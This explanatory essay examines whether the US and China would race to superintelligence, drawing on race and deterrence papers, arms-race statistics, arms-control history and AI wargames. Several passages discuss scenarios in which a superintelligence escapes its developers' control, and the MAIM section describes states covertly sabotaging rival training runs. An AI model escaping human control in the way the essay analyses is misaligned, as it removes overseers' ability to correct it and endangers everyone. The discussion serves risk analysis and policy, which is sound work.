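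Katzke and Futerman oppose a race, but their example shows why racing can look reasonable. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, which Washington regards as equally bad. A government that puts national survival first will go ahead because 10% is less than 20%, even though losing control could kill everyone on Earth.

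Advocates also claim that a lead makes AI safer. A developer with a two-year lead can stop for three months to fix a dangerous fault and stay ahead, whereas a developer with a one-month lead would fall behind. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend.

A lead might also bring bargaining power. Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. On this view, a rival with no hope of winning has little reason to refuse.

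The claims about safety and bargaining are weaker than the claim about coming second. Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of mere months could be decisive during a rapid takeoff, and the United States now leads by only months. If months are decisive, a government may have to choose between using them for safety work and keeping the advantage it was racing for. The plan therefore needs a much longer lead. It also needs a government that would use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. The administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern for alignment.

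The proposed deal has a commitment problem. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* draws on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who gave two main reasons why rational states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. The second reason is especially relevant here because a state with a strategic monopoly could break a promise of noninterference whenever it liked, and Beijing would know this in advance. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to make the promise at exactly the time when it would be least believable.

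### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from two of the advocates' assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. They conclude that a racing state would have to get past three dangers in turn.

The earliest danger is war. If China believes that an American project will make its nuclear deterrent ineffective, it has reason to attack before the project is finished. It might choose a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, judging that the United States would not start a nuclear war over damaged data centres. China could instead steal the technology, which would let it keep pace and eliminate the American lead. Security strong enough to prevent theft would protect that lead but give China more reason to use force.

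Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, given the data centres, electricity and researchers that the project would need.
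- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the lead that was supposed to buy time for safety does not exist.

A state that avoids war still has to control the superintelligence it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the state is to fail, but they argue that the risk is greater if, as advocates of seeking dominance assume, superintelligence would let one state defeat any army. An AI that powerful would also threaten the state that built it if nobody controlled it. And for one state to get that far ahead, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control as the old ones stopped working.

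The last danger is that winning the race could end the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China, which would make a coup much easier. To prevent one, developers would have to build an AI that refused unlawful orders from its own operators, as a soldier should. Deciding which orders it should refuse takes public debate, and a secret crash programme leaves no room for that.

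Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. They give payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table seems to have these last two figures the wrong way round. Read in the usual order, it gives 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. If the lone racer gets the 2, as their argument requires, a state should hold back when it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because 10 is so much larger than 1, and these payoffs are illustrative rather than estimated.

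### Do the race's own assumptions defeat it?

Someone who is certain of both assumptions cannot expect China to see American superintelligence as a mortal threat and also wait quietly for it to arrive. Including war also changes the numerical example about American and Chinese superintelligence. If racing carried a separate 11% chance of war, and war would be as bad as the other disasters, the total risk of racing would rise to 20%, the same as the risk of holding back.

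The argument about war is weaker when governments are uncertain, though, as they usually are. A government that sees a one in ten chance of a decisive advantage might reasonably spend hundreds of billions of dollars to avoid coming second, but it would probably not bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres and risk losing cities in retaliation. At that level of belief, states would race without much danger of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may well be in roughly this position, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity.

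Beliefs about the threat from a rival's AI can change during the race. If that AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, a threat that had looked speculative would become urgent. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis because it feared a shift in power. A race could therefore look safe for years and become dangerous near the end, when there is least time to negotiate.

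The argument about loss of control depends less on what governments believe, because a system can escape control even if no government believed in it beforehand. Disbelief may even increase this danger by discouraging precautions. The argument about power at home undermines the assumption that winning the race would keep the country free, and so makes victory less attractive. But an American could accept all of it and still prefer the risk of an American dictatorship to the risk of a Chinese one.

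Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and the trap does not apply to this more modest form of competition. In practice, seeking a general advantage is hard to separate from racing to superintelligence, since the companies that sell AI services are also building the most capable models. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from most civilian AI, but a large commercial data centre could still alarm Beijing.

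### A rival that may not be racing

The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues also finds three dangers in a race, but one of them is being overtaken rather than tyranny at home. The paper mentions tyranny at home only as an objection to Aschenbrenner.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing, since they see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If that is right, a highly public American race could draw China into a contest that the United States might lose. However, the evidence concerns public behaviour, and a government could conceal a secret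 programme or begin one quickly. Späth disagrees with them about the stakes and treats second place in the contest between the two countries as a real and growing loss.

Rendall and colleagues also describe ways a race could lead to war without anyone deciding on a preventive attack. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think. Both sides might misjudge the balance of power and enter a crisis expecting to win. A hidden cyberattack might already have compromised one side's systems. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of war.

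In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before people understand what is happening. The name comes from the 2010 stock market "flash crash". He writes that stable deterrence between Washington and Moscow took years of diplomacy and military contacts to develop, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

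Loss of control is the third danger. A race shortens the time for safety research, takes money and people away from it, and makes the two countries less willing to work on it together. Rendall and colleagues add that one reckless developer can be enough to cause a loss of control. If ten developers each judge whether a system is safe to build, it will be built if the most optimistic one thinks it is safe, even if the other nine hold back. A single American project would not solve this problem unless it could stop every other project.

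The two papers recommend different policies. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on capability, because better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. They put more weight on safety research, including research that one country does alone and then gives away, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This advice is sound even if they are wrong about China, because a country that is racing needs its rival's systems to be safe too.

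### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of attack might deter a state from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. They argue that a state cannot tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival will either lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. Other states will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has little reason to start.

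They describe a ladder of measures that a state could take against a rival's project:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
- physical strikes on the same targets
- attacks or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical strikes would be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a saboteur can hide the damage among ordinary faults. Strikes would also be hard to defend against. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

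Governments would still need to keep the standoff stable. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to explain the escalation ladder to each other so that none mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities and using inspections to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. They intend the standoff to delay superintelligence and give states a reason to accept verification, not to last for decades.

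Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Progress in AI may offer no such event. Models get better at research in small steps, and each step looks like a poor reason to start a conflict. If states wait for an unmistakable sign, they may act too late.

Rivals may not see the danger at all. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) assumes rivals can monitor AI progress and stop it early enough to prevent superintelligence. Satellites can find large buildings, but they cannot detect a new algorithm that gets far more out of the same chips.

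The threat may also be hard to believe. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading here as well, because a state that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already suffered the worst, whereas a saboteur strikes first and still has everything to lose if the other side hits back.

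Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Covert sabotage is attractive because the victim may never notice it, but a threat deters only a government that knows about it. A government whose training run fails for no obvious reason may run it again. If it suspects sabotage, it may hide the next project better or try to finish it sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent geopolitical advantage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise presents the proposal as a forecast of what frightened states will do. States may attempt sabotage even if it is unwise, so showing that it is unwise does not refute the forecast. Supporters can also argue that stopping one very large training run should take far fewer than hundreds of strikes, at least while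 such runs need enormous data centres.

This defends the forecast reasonably well, but the strategy less well. Deterrence works only if a government expects sabotage early enough to change its plans, and expects it to do more than delay them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats the whole idea as an example of technologists' hype about AI and deterrence. The proposals for clearer communication and for data centres away from cities seem useful even if Lonergan is right, since they would reduce the harm from attacks that states might attempt anyway.

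The objections to MAIM also weaken part of the Manhattan Trap argument. If China could not find or disable an American project, or would not dare to try, a race is less likely to cause a preventive war. Critics who think sabotage is too unlikely to deter anyone should not also cite the risk of sabotage as a reason not to race.

### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

Much of the argument over seeking dominance depends on whether AI could take away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could reveal the positions of submarines, find mobile missile launchers, or help to build an impenetrable missile defence. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

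Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection, doubts that AI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, the rival could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. An attacker that destroyed 97 of 100 hidden warheads would still face three, and Katzke and Futerman themselves observe that the United States would not risk one major city to win a war with China. Interceptors would also take time to build, and a worried rival could use that time to add decoys and warheads.

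Rendall and colleagues answer that people may be no better placed to judge what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are to judge how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule the danger out, but it is an equally good reason not to assume that superintelligence would succeed, and the case for a race depends on that assumption. They also point out that even a groundless fear of a disarming attack could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Rivals' beliefs about superintelligence therefore matter separately from what it can do.

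| | **Rivals believe it would cancel their deterrent** | **Rivals do not believe it** |
|---|---|---|
| **It would** | The prize is enormous, and so is the danger of a preventive attack | The prize is enormous, and an attack is unlikely until rivals change their minds |
| **It would not** | There is no decisive prize, but the danger of an attack remains | There is no decisive prize and little danger of a preventive attack |

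If Fearon is right, a state could come second and survive. It might still suffer cyberattacks, economic decline or dependence on the winner, but it could try to recover from these losses. The case for accepting a 10% risk of losing control would then be much weaker. The worst position for everyone is in the lower left of the table, where states risk war over an advantage nobody can obtain. Boasting about military supremacy through AI pushes rivals toward that position, whatever the technology turns out to do.

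Argument alone cannot establish which of the four cases is real. It can reveal inconsistent beliefs, such as that superintelligence would overthrow any nuclear power and that nuclear powers would let a rival build it. It can also reveal a plan's assumptions, such as that a government would use its lead to work on safety. But it cannot supply the probabilities, and the 10% and 20% in Katzke and Futerman's example are assumed. Whether leaders would attack, hold back or keep a promise depends on how they behave under pressure, and the closest evidence comes from earlier arms races and from wargames in which people play leaders.

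## What past arms races and arms control show

Since the 1970s, political scientists have counted arms races and wars to find out whether arms races lead to war. Most start from a list of militarised disputes, which are confrontations in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. They then check whether disputes became wars more often when both sides had been arming rapidly beforehand.

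### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 disputes between great powers and found that 82% of those preceded by an arms race ended in war, compared with 4% of the others. Critics objected that his index could mistake one country's build-up for a race between two. He had also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so he counted a single war many times. In 1983 Paul Diehl tried to replicate the result with a different measure and disputes from 1816 to 1970, and he found no reliable link between arms races and war.

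Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing several measures of an arms race against several lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table gives one of her results beside the earlier ones.

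| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, an arms race roughly triples the chance that a dispute becomes a war. But about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

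Studies of disputes can't show much about deterrence, because when an arms race deters two states from a dispute, that success never enters the data. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore identified arms races first, among pairs of "strategic rivals" between 1816 and 1993, and then looked at what followed. Rivals that had been racing were more likely than other rivals to have disputes and to go to war. The result held in a model that separates getting into a dispute from escalating it, and the paper found no sign that arms races deter conflict.

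Comparing rivals with other rivals also partly addresses another problem, which is that hostility may cause both the arming and the war. Suppose that arming has no effect, and that 30 of 100 disputes between bitter enemies become wars, compared with 10 of 200 disputes between milder rivals. If 60 of the bitter disputes but only 20 of the mild ones follow an arms race, then 24% of the disputes with an arms race become wars, against 10% of the rest. Those rates are close to Sample's, although racing caused none of the wars in this example.

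Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers should work out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. If racing itself causes war, governments would make war less likely by limiting military AI. If hostility causes both, such a limit might achieve little, and an understanding about Taiwan could do more. An indirect effect is also plausible, since a build-up may strengthen hardliners who then block a compromise. Gibler and colleagues' design makes a purely spurious link less likely but cannot exclude it, because some rivals are more hostile than others and states that expect a war have good reason to arm. An arms race between rivals is at least a warning sign, and these studies offer little support for the idea that it keeps the peace.

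The Cold War is the great exception. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads but never fought each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of proxy wars, none of which led to direct war between them. In their model, the chance of direct war depends on how often great powers get involved in such conflicts, how often their involvement escalates and how often they manage to de-escalate. The absence of direct war could mean that escalation was rare, or that it was common and leaders were good at stopping it.

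Kempkey and colleagues favour the second explanation. They report that US early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. Leaders coped because they had channels to the other side, hours to decide and a shared understanding of where the nuclear red lines were. Their loose control over proxies also kept local clashes from spreading. Faster, more automated wars could erode all of these conditions. The false alarms support the argument only partly, because each one that an officer correctly dismissed is also evidence that the safeguards worked. But the absence of escalations is less reassuring than it sounds, because a record of none in 40 independent proxy wars would still be compatible with a risk of about 7% in each.

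### Is the AI contest an arms race?

The statistical studies define an arms race as a rapid, simultaneous military build-up by two rivals. Diehl's measure requires both states' military spending to grow by roughly 8% a year or more for three years. The United States and China fell short of this in the years to 2025. China's official military budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, and the US budget grew more slowly. This is a rough check because China's true spending is higher than its official budget, but neither country was arming as fast as Britain and Germany did before 1914.

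Paul Scharre applied a similar test to AI. As Kempkey and colleagues summarise his 2021 article, he argued that competition over AI is not an arms race because military spending on it falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks one. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology that can't be counted as battleships can, and he thought the situation was better described as an ordinary security dilemma.

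The spending test fits AI poorly, though. Companies pay for most frontier AI, and the cost of building a private data centre does not appear in a defence budget even if the armed forces later rent it. Counting all commercial investment would be no better, since any boom in a useful technology would then qualify as an arms race. The test can show that defence ministries are not spending on AI at an abnormal rate, but it is a poor measure of how much military capacity is growing.

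Some military uses of AI look much more like a traditional arms race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars tend not to call the whole contest an arms race but accept that it could include one in weapons. Kempkey and colleagues describe how this works in Ukraine, where Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia modules that recognise targets in the last phase of flight, and a Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 targets a week. Other armed forces watch what works and fund it. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that wars like this speed up military AI, but think the effect on the risk of a great-power war is uncertain and possibly modest. One reason is that cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive, which favours defenders.

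Whether competition over AI is called an arms race may matter less than the relationship between the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues cite research that finds arms races most dangerous between existing rivals, which these two countries are. Even if the label is rejected, the competition could still be a race in the sense of the formal models, because two states can give up safety for speed while their defence budgets barely change.

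### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals would often both gain by limiting them, yet few do. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed an explanation in 2020, which Katzke and Futerman apply to AI. A state will trust a treaty only if it can see that the other side is complying. But inspections may also reveal where the other side's forces are, how good they are and how to destroy them. A treaty therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it helps an attacker. Coe and Vaynman argue that often no level of inspection meets both conditions, and that the rivals then prefer to keep arming.

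Iraq in the 1990s shows why a state might fear that arms inspections will expose it to spying and attack. United Nations inspectors were there to find banned weapons, but in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain had bombed those services, among other targets in Iraq, a month earlier.

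In a 2023 article, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identified two features of a technology that affect how bad the problem is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how far the technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy. If it is everywhere, inspectors looking for one thing will see many others. Arms control is therefore most likely to succeed when military use is easy to recognise and the technology is not widely integrated.

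Five attempts at cooperation between rivals show how much this explains.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of those it had, but only once a system of international control was working. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the State Department that spring, was the basis for the offer. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity itself. Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June, adding punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

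The Soviet Union instead wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. It and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted in December, and the plan failed without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

According to studies that Hatz reviews, the plan gradually lost support because of growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The trade-off between transparency and security supports that conclusion. Inspectors would have visited Soviet mines and factories and learned how far the Soviet bomb project had got, while America still had bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

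Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If they are right, Beijing is unlikely to accept a cap on AI that takes effect while the United States is ahead, especially if American chip controls stay in place. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has this weakness in an extreme form, because the United States would share the benefits only after it had won.

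### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed one another during the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither navy wanted such an incident to start a war, and in May 1972 they signed an agreement to prevent that.

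The modest rules required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from aiming guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks. The two navies would report incidents directly to each other and meet every year to discuss them. The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, and it needed no inspectors because a captain could see any violation against his own ship.

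Serious incidents became less common, and the agreement survived the bad relations of the early 1980s. Some confrontations still occurred. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the American ships had a right to be there. But the agreement gave professionals a routine, private way to deal with such events, and both sides benefited immediately without giving anything up.

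The Chinese-American equivalent has worked less well. A 1998 agreement set up regular talks on safety at sea but contained few rules. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest against the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in 2026 could be suspended in the same way. A government may be tempted to close a channel as a punishment when relations are bad, which is also when the channel is most useful.

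### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it in a country with nuclear weapons. That made a treaty easy for the United States to sign. The convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

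The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which did weapons work under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no clear picture of the programme until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Some of the people who ran it later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

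Biological research has both of the features that Vaynman and Volpe describe as obstacles. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and such equipment is used throughout medicine and industry. Governments later tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft that had taken years to negotiate. It argued that inspectors would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk and would probably still miss a determined cheater. In the US view, then, the draft failed both halves of Coe and Vaynman's test.

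The Soviet programme is the strongest historical argument against relying on an unverified promise to stop dangerous AI research. It also shows that cheating can work against a country's own interests, since the Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons that it never used and that killed some of its own citizens.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but they did not ratify the treaty for sixteen years. American officials suspected from distant seismic readings that the Soviet Union was breaking the limit. But rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Experts disagreed about how much to correct for this.

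The American and Soviet governments decided to let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at the test site. In August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave crushed the cable, instruments recorded how fast it shortened, and the scientists could use that to calculate the size of the explosion. Both countries also recorded the seismic waves so they could check one method against the other.

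The risk of letting a rival's instruments so close to a nuclear weapon was acceptable because the visitors needed only one number. The verification rules that followed let the host fit devices that stopped the equipment from picking up signals about the weapon's design. The two governments signed those rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The experiment also introduced weapons scientists to each other who worked together on nuclear security after the Soviet collapse.

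Two demonstrations arranged in advance could not show whether either side would catch a secret violation. But they did shift the argument from motives to measurement, which the scientists could settle. The political conditions were also unusually good, since Gorbachev wanted agreements and the treaty's generous limit required neither side to give up much.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but later amendments required a complete phase-out. Developing countries got extra time and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined after the fund was created. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the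 substances it covers.

The incentives were unusually favourable. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would prevent so much skin cancer that America would gain even if it acted alone. This is close to "Safe Harmony" in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a state holds back without needing any assurance. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries had little to gain by refusing.

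Scientists can detect violations of the CFC ban by measuring the air, without inspecting a country's military sites. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and in 2019 they used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

The Montreal Protocol shows that the United States, the Soviet Union and China could all join a strict agreement against a shared danger. It is weaker evidence that great powers could do the same for AI, because nobody expected ozone-depleting chemicals to give a country global dominance.

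### Applying the two conditions to AI

The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's conditions to some of these cases and to AI. The classifications are approximate.

| | Can outsiders tell forbidden use from permitted use? | Is it spread through the economy or armed forces? |
|---|---|---|
| **Large nuclear tests** | Yes | No |
| **Work with dangerous germs** | Rarely | Yes, in medicine, farming and industry |
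| **CFCs** | Yes, from air samples | Yes, but few uses involve military secrets |
| **AI in general** | Rarely | Yes, and increasingly |
| **Very large training runs** | Partly: their size is visible, their purpose is not | Partly: there are few sites, but they also serve customers |

Wide use of a technology does not always prevent an agreement to limit it, as the case of CFCs shows. It is an obstacle when inspectors are likely to come across something a state needs to hide, and there is little of that kind in a refrigerator factory.

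Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are optimistic about a treaty against building superintelligence because they think such a project would meet both conditions. It would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI, and no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. States could also protect their secrets by separating the computers that train frontier models from those that run military AI. Because the danger is so great, Katzke and Futerman expect governments to tolerate some leaks of sensitive information.

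Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger on integration than on distinguishability, because nobody can say in advance which of the ever larger commercial models would cross the threshold. They concede that the task would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less compute. Keeping military and training computers apart is also much cheaper before the data centres are built.

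Negotiators can sometimes avoid having to distinguish between two kinds of technology by restricting both. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of certain ranges whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to tell one kind from the other. A limit on the size of AI training runs, whatever their purpose, would work similarly. It would also stop harmless projects, and since those may be worth a great deal of money, companies would resist the limit more than armies resisted losing some missiles.

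An agreement would be easier to reach early, because inspections will expose more secrets as AI spreads through the economy and armed forces. But governments are least likely to want one before they have seen serious harm. Scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer before countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Equally clear evidence of harm from AI might arrive only after the technology has become much harder to inspect.

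### How far the nuclear analogy can be trusted

Most of these cases concern nuclear weapons or the Cold War, and much of the writing on AI governance draws on the same history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works acknowledge large differences between the two technologies. Companies develop AI, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and chips emit no radiation. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to this. There is also less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

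Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because most of these authors are not looking for an institution to copy. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to AI. Others use nuclear history to argue that radical plans deserve a hearing. Between 1944 and 1951, senior officials seriously discussed handing the most powerful weapon in history to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier.

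Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which failed to keep its main ideas from Soviet spies despite extreme secrecy. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last moment in the belief that rivals will still be far behind. This is a reason to doubt that a country could rely on a long lead to give it time for safety work.

Hatz suggests that such warnings do not depend on the two technologies being closely similar. That seems too generous, because a lesson from a failure depends on relevant similarities as much as a lesson from a success does. We can learn about AI from the Baruch Plan's failure only if China today resembles the Soviet Union of 1946 in the ways that made the plan fail. The review also left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations for AI, so it was likely to find people who thought the analogy useful.

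There are few historical cases to learn from. There has been only one nuclear age, so we can't test how it would have gone without the Baruch Plan or with a different Soviet leader. Historians also study famous treaties more than agreements that officials considered but never proposed. The five cases here are themselves well known and not a random sample. Four of them date from 1972 or from 1987 and 1988, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving, so better relations might explain both the agreements and their success.

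The United States and the Soviet Union signed both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Incidents at Sea Agreement in the spring of 1972, so the political climate cannot fully explain why the Soviet Union treated them differently. The Soviet navy largely kept to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which each side could see every violation by the other and neither gained much from one. The Soviet government secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no way to check compliance.

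## What wargames, experiments and opinion surveys show

Rivals have had to choose between an arms race and an agreement only a handful of times, but wargames let researchers put people in that position repeatedly. Most games about AI are tabletop exercises, in which small groups play governments or companies for a few hours and a facilitator decides the results of their choices. Because the players face no real consequences, games are better for finding ways a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is.

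### Players who race and break agreements

The longest series is Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams committed to their actions before seeing anyone else's, and they could keep some secret. Each team had its own conditions for winning, but they could also all lose.

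When all research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They usually sided with their own governments, forming an American bloc and a Chinese one. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips led the Chinese team to seize TSMC's factories in Taiwan by force. Such disruptions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and they made the world less stable.

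Cooperation was rare and fragile. Teams often opened negotiations near the end of the game but usually ran out of time before finding terms that suited both governments. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and made cheating easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

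In almost all games, the facilitator also asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and none did. Lack of knowledge about AI probably doesn't explain this, because in at least 25 of the 43 games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

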